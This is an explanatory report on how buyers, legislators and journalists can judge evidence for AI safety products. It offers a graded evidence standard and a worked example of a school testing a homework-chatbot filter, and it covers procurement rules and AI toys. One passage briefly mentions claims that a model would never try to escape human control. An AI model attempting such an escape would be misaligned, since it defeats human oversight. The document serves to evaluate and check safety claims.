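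Track records are the best of Goldman's five sources of evidence for an outsider judging experts. In his example, most people can't check an astronomer's calculations, but they can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, and if it does, they have some reason to trust the next calculation. A legislator can ask two disagreeing experts for written predictions they made about the last generation of models before its release, and then compare those predictions with what happened. Many experts will have none, and a few lucky guesses prove little, but asking is easy and gives people a reason to make predictions that others can check.

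### Room for early and unorthodox work

Any fixed test will reject some good work because it is new. A journal can't join the Committee on Publication Ethics or the Directory of Open Access Journals until it has operated for a year, so every honest journal starts without two of the usual signs of legitimacy. Similarly, an AI safety researcher with an original idea may have no benchmark results to report because nobody has built a suitable benchmark yet.

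Lakatos thought that new research programmes deserve lenient treatment, and he knew the harm authorities can do by enforcing their own view of science. The Catholic Church banned Copernicus's theory as pseudoscience in 1616 and, by Lakatos's account, kept the ban until 1820. The Soviet Communist Party also called genetics pseudoscience and persecuted geneticists. A legislator who wrote one school's definition of safety research into a funding law would do far less harm, but could still deny funding to an approach that later turned out to be right.

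Judging safety work by the claims made for it avoids much of the danger of dismissing unusual research as sham. A researcher who says "this might work, and we haven't tested it" has made a modest claim that is probably true, however strange the idea. The work becomes safety-washing only when someone sells the idea as protection that already works. Research funders can wait ten years for an odd idea to succeed, but a school that buys a weapons scanner needs it to find knives this term and has no obligation to wait for an unproven product to work.

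## What evidence should a seller supply, and how can a buyer check it?

A school that can't wait years to learn whether a scanner works can demand evidence before it signs a contract. The standard below lists what to ask of anyone who sells an AI safety product. It is new and draws on the studies and cases described so far, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

### Seven things to ask for

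| Evidence | What it proves | What faking it would cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim that names the product version, the setting, the harm and the error rates | That a test could show the seller to be wrong | Nothing at first, but a false figure is easier to sue over than a slogan | Anyone who reads it |
| A test plan with a date before the test | That the seller didn't choose the measure after seeing the results | Little, because the seller can run the test in private and then file the plan | Anyone, if a register keeps the date and the old versions |
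| Results on data the seller has not seen | That the product works on more than the examples its makers practised on | A leak or a theft, if the tester keeps the data secret | The buyer or evaluator who holds the data |
| Failures and false alarms, with the number of tests and the uncertainty | How much protection the product gives, and how much trouble it causes | Little if only the seller runs the test | Anyone who can repeat the test |
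| A retest by a party the seller neither chooses nor pays directly | That the result doesn't depend on the seller's honesty | A bribe, or a special version for the tester | The buyer, regulator or shop that commissions the retest |
| Incident reports after the sale | What goes wrong in use, and whether the seller fixes it | Little while only the seller can see the failures | Customers who keep their own logs, and regulators |
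| A contractual remedy if the claim fails | That the seller expects to pass a retest | The refund, provided that someone runs the retest | The buyer and its lawyer |

A specific claim, a dated plan and a table of results are worth having because they commit the seller to something that other people can check later, even though a careless seller can write all three in an afternoon. Tests on data the seller hasn't seen and a retest by an outside party are stronger evidence, because the seller can't produce either alone.

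A buyer can make the dated plan harder to abuse by asking for a list of every test the seller has run on that version. A seller that ran five tests would then have to lie in writing to report only the best one. The seller should also already have its evidence when it makes the claim, as the FTC now requires of Workado.

The seller can still pay for a retest. In Gujarat's current system, factories pay a fixed price for their audits and do not choose the auditor.

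### Levels of evidence

| Level | What the seller supplies | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Assertion | A slogan such as "industry-leading protection" | Almost nothing, since good and bad sellers both use such slogans |
| 1. Specific claim | Version, setting, harm and both error rates, from the seller's own test | What to test, and what to hold the seller to |
| 2. Planned test | The same, with a plan dated before the test, all the results and their uncertainty | That the seller probably didn't pick its best result, if its list of tests is complete |
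| 3. Independent retest | The same, with a test on unseen data by a party the seller doesn't choose or pay directly | How well this version performed when the tester tried it |
| 4. Replication with monitoring | The same, with a second independent test, new tests after updates, incident reports and a remedy | Whether the product keeps working, and who pays if it doesn't |

The levels grade the evidence, not the product, so a filter that fails a level 4 test has excellent evidence against it. A small firm keeping spam out of its staff chatbot may reasonably accept level 1. A school buying protection for children should want level 3, and a buyer whose product could cause a death should want level 4.

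One company's statement can mix several levels of evidence. In December 2026, Amazon removed AI toys from its website, including those of the robot maker Miko. Miko defended its product with three pieces of evidence, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). It said that its robot beat leading general-purpose AI models on its internal child-safety benchmarks. It named no version, test or score, so this is little more than an assertion, and models built for adults are an easy comparison for a toy meant for ages 5 to 10. It then cited a certificate related to COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, but privacy is a separate issue from what the robot says. Finally, it pointed out that PIRG had named Miko as having the most consistent safeguards in its 2026 report. PIRG ran its own tests, so this is by far the best evidence of the three, though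 it compares Miko with other toys and doesn't show how often the robot still fails.

### Buying a filter for a homework chatbot

In this invented example, a school district runs a homework chatbot that receives 100,000 messages a week, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. A vendor offers the district a filter called Mossgate 4.2. According to the brochure, Mossgate blocked all 300 harmful messages in the vendor's tests.

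A filter that catches every harmful message in a test may still miss some in use. If it misses a share *p* of harmful messages, its chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the largest value that still gives a perfect score at least a 5% chance. For 300 tests, that limit is 0.99%, so the filter may still miss about one harmful message in 100. When *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

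The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble what pupils will send. If the vendor wrote ten messages and reworded each one 30 times, the evidence is closer to ten tests than to 300, and by the same formula the miss rate could be as high as 26%. Ordinary testing also can't establish that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Under the rule, a seller would need three million independent tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million.

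The district therefore asks for a specific claim. The vendor answers that version 4.2, on its default setting, blocks at least 95% of English messages that ask for sexual content, weapons or methods of self-harm, and blocks at most 2% of other messages. The district can test this claim, though it is less impressive than the brochure.

Before the test, staff write down how they will score it. Three counsellors then write 300 harmful messages in the way pupils write, and a colleague draws 2,000 harmless ones at random from last year's logs and removes the names. A random sample will include some messages that a crude filter would block, such as questions about the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet*. The district sends all the messages through an ordinary customer account so that the vendor can't prepare a special version.

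Mossgate misses 15 of the 300 harmful messages and blocks 40 of the 2,000 harmless ones. Its estimated catch rate is therefore 95% (95% confidence interval about 92% to 97%), and its estimated false alarm rate is 2% (about 1.5% to 2.7%). Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically leave out such intervals. The test result is consistent with the vendor's claim but doesn't prove it, because the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 92%. To be 95% confident that the filter catches at least 95% of such messages, the district would have needed to see eight misses or fewer.

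If the best estimates are right, an average week looks like this:

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter raises an alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Filter lets the message through | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are right, or about 4.5%. The filter is working exactly as the vendor promised, but harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If the vendor had tested Mossgate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 98% of its alarms would have been right, and the vendor could have truthfully advertised that figure.

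Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot merely asks the pupil to rephrase the question, about 2,000 unnecessary requests a week may be worth it to stop 95 harmful messages. If a counsellor spends three minutes on every alarm, the alarms take about 105 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs. Catching every harmful message would raise the share of correct alarms only to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.7%. A district that plans to have people read the alarms should therefore press the seller hardest to reduce false alarms.

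After the sale, random checks are unlikely to find the messages Mossgate misses. Each week it lets through nearly 98,000 messages, including five it should have caught. Someone who read 300 of the 98,000 at random would have about a 1.5% chance of finding even one of the five. A quarter in which no misses are found therefore proves little, and the district would learn more by sending a new batch of test messages every few months.

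### Writing the remedy into the contract

The district could demand a refund if Mossgate misses more than 22 of 300 harmful messages in a retest. A filter that truly catches 95% of harmful messages would fail that test only about 3% of the time, while one that catches 90% would fail about 93% of the time. If the contract instead required Mossgate to catch at least 95% in the retest, allowing only 15 misses, the 95% filter would fail 43% of the time by chance, and a sensible vendor would refuse.

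With a refund of $10,000, each retest would cost the vendor of the 95% filter $300 on average, and the vendor of the 90% filter $9,300. This meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, because the promise costs a bad seller far more than a good one. A pass is also informative, because the worse filter passes 7% of the time and the better one 97%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.07.

A refund promise is worthless if the vendor expects nobody to run the retest or goes out of business before the refund is due. Paying each quarter's fee after the retest protects the district better.

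Some other terms also matter:

- The vendor tells the district before it changes the filter, and the district can keep the old version until it has tested the new one.
- The district can share its results with other buyers. Some software licences forbid customers to publish tests.
- A failed retest lets the district leave without paying the remaining fees, which some of Evolv's contracts with schools didn't allow.
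- The vendor reports serious failures at other customers' sites, with names removed, because one district may never see a rare fault.

### American federal purchasing rules

American federal agencies already have rules much like the middle of this standard. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies that run independent tests to use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should be as close as possible to the data the product will handle in use. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to test, and contracts must allow regular monitoring, for example every quarter. An agency can let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must oversee the tests closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to reproduce the results.

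The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, along with later renewals of older contracts, but it has some large gaps. Agencies must test competing products before choosing one, but only "to the greatest extent practicable". The memo also exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, so a filter bundled with office software might not be tested at all. There seems to be no public count of how many agencies run the tests.

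A second memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers political neutrality and truthfulness rather than safety. It requires agencies buying a language model to ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test scores, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. The seller or the model's developer writes all the documents, so this minimum reaches level 1 at best. Agencies can also ask for test results and methods if they think they need them.

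The memo's contract terms would work well for safety claims. Agencies should make the chosen requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers ready-made wording for solicitations and contracts under the memo (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

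The newest of these rules is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated tests of a language model for safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors, and suspend the model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or significantly worsens its performance. Advance notice is safer, because the homework chatbot would handle 100,000 messages in the seven days before the vendor had to tell the district.

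The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor therefore can't use its standard licence to forbid the tests. But if the government ends a contract because the vendor broke it, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model is capped at 25% of the order. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a deviation from GSA's existing regulations, and a formal rulemaking is due to follow.

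None of these rules binds a school district, but a district can copy their wording, as some cities already copy questions from the GovAI Coalition.

### Guidance on how to test

NIST, the American standards agency, has written mostly for the people who run tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its January 2026 draft, which covers voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST sensibly invited procurement specialists, who have to read the results, to comment alongside engineers.

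NIST's AI centre has an agreement with GSA that may affect buyers more directly. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre will help write guidelines for assessing AI systems before federal agencies use them, and help develop tools for measuring their performance afterwards. The centre is also working on harder measurements, such as uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments in November on a draft about uplift.

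NIST also launched a testing programme in July 2026 that withholds its data from developers so that they can't train on the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says the programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and will add language processing later. Withholding the data is the right design for level 3, but a school district can't yet use the programme to choose a chatbot filter.

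Other groups have focused on how developers report their tests. Under STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, developers would give enough detail about tests of chemical and biological risks for an outsider to judge them. An international network of government AI institutes, including those of Britain, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Better reports help a buyer see what a developer did, but even an honest, complete report of the seller's own test is only level 2.

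### The EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that marks exams or screens job applicants. For most of the uses the Act lists, the company does the assessment itself and signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, and AI in some products that already needed outside approval, but the company generally chooses and pays that body. An ordinary chatbot filter isn't on the high-risk list.

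The Act is stronger on the period after the sale, because companies that sell high-risk systems must monitor them and report serious incidents to the authorities. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. If a vendor cites the Act, a buyer should therefore ask which of the Act's duties apply today.

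The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, from September 2025, plans a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems, plus an £11 million fund for new methods. It doesn't set a test that products must pass. Starting with the testers makes some sense, since a compulsory test is only as good as the people who run it, but for now British buyers have to write their own requirements.

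### Amazon's AI toys

A large retailer can demand evidence without waiting for a law. Since September 2025, Amazon has required yearly testing or a document check by an approved organisation for every children's toy in its American and Canadian stores, according to *Toy Sellers Alert*, an Amazon staff notice. In the European version, described in Link-trans' *Amazon’s New “Direct Validation” Policy*, the seller picks and pays a laboratory from Amazon's list, but the laboratory sends the result straight to Amazon.

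This makes a certificate much harder to forge, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the seller can still look for the most lenient laboratory on the list. The European toy standards the laboratories use cover physical and electrical safety, not what a toy says to a child.

For AI toys, Amazon told PIRG that brands must be "pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". Amazon didn't specify those requirements in the statement, which Giella quotes. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that had asked Amazon to remove the toys, said that a few had "slipped through the cracks" and that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future. Walmart says it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Until the shops publish what they test, a parent can conclude only that Amazon or Walmart could have refused the toy. That is better evidence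 than a registry entry, but it doesn't reach level 3.

California and New York are banning some AI toys without waiting for a test. California will ban certain AI companion toys for children under 16 for four years from January 1, 2027, and New York will ban certain chatbot toys for children 12 and under for five years from February 22. The bans will also keep good toys off the market, but they give the states time to decide what evidence toymakers should have to produce.

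### The cost to small vendors

Testing costs a small seller more per sale than a large one. In *Product Compliance 2026*, a post on Amazon's European seller forum, a retailer with more than 3,000 listings covered by the toy rules refused to pay for laboratory tests. Some of the toys sold only five or six times a year, and the retailer couldn't see how to add £50 to the price of each. This is only one retailer's complaint, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. A £300 test adds £50 to the cost of each toy if six are sold, but only 3p if 10,000 are sold.

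The retailer also pointed out that it didn't make the toys. Sharing one test among everyone who sells a product would remove most of this cost. Many filter vendors likewise resell the same underlying model with different settings. They could share a test of the model and pay separately only to test their own changes.

Buyers can also pay part of the cost. If three counsellors each spend two days writing messages, at $400 a day, the district's test costs $2,400 in wages. Ten districts could split that and share the results. A three-person company with a good filter might prefer this kind of test to a SOC 2 report or an expensive trade fair stand, because the test gives it a way to beat a famous rival.

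Some small vendors will still lose sales they deserved. Buyers can reduce this harm by asking for evidence in proportion to the risk and by running a short paid pilot with a vendor that has reached only level 1.

### What a seller may keep secret

A filter vendor has good reason to hide how its filter works, because attackers could use the details to get around it. Testers only need to send messages and see what the filter does. Vought likewise tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable and to ask instead for enough information to judge how the vendor manages risk.

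Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June draft of the GSA clause that exempted trade secrets from the documents a contractor had to supply. Such an exemption is reasonable if it protects a filter's method, including its code. It should not let a vendor withhold how often the filter fails, because that would defeat the purpose of requiring the documents.

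Specific failures are harder to disclose, because a list of the messages that got through would help attackers. The vendor can publish the number of failures of each kind and show the examples only to customers who agree to keep them private. Once it has fixed the fault, it can release the examples more widely. For the largest AI developers, some of the evidence concerns staff and procedures, which an outsider can check only with access to the company's internal operations.

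### Sellers who prepare for the test

Sellers will try to score well on whatever buyers measure. If a buyer always uses the same test messages, a vendor can train its filter on them. Keeping the messages secret protects only the first test if the filter runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor receives every message and can store it. A buyer should write new messages for each retest or run the filter on its own machines. Vought suggests that agencies consider the second option.

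Several items in the standard are meant to block other tricks. A vendor can catch every harmful message by blocking nearly everything, so the buyer also counts false alarms. A vendor can give a careful version to known testers and a cheaper one to everybody else, so the buyer tests through an ordinary account. A vendor can also narrow its claim until it is true but useless, for example by promising to block only messages that contain a particular swear word. No test will expose that, so the buyer has to check that the claim covers the harm they are worried about.

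Some preparation is welcome. If the test messages are new each time and resemble what pupils really send, the easiest way for a seller to score well is to build a better filter. The danger is greatest where tests least resemble real use, as with claims that a powerful model would never try to escape human control. For such claims, a seller can reach level 3 only by narrowing the claim to how the model behaved in a particular set of simulations.

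### Questions to ask

A buyer can refuse to pay, and should use that power before signing:

- Which version and setting does your claim cover, and which harm?
- Out of how many tests did it fail, and how many false alarms did it raise?
- Can we test it with our own data now, and again after every update?
- What was the last serious failure, and what did you change afterwards?
- What do we get back if it fails a retest?

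A legislator can make companies produce evidence that no single buyer could get:

- Who chooses the tester, who sets the fee, and who can stop publication?
- What access does the bill mean by "independent evaluation"?
- Which failures must a company report, to whom, and how quickly?
- Does the bill cover free products, and AI that vendors add to existing software?
- What does a company lose if its safety claim turns out to be false?

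A journalist can't compel anyone to answer, but can publish the refusal and ask people the company didn't suggest:

- The product stops 95% of what, and who chose the examples?
- Is the company comparing it with its last version, a rival or nothing at all?
- Who paid for the test, and could the testers have published a bad result?
- What did the company promise a year ago, and has the wording changed?
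- Can an outside expert try the product this week, without the company's help?
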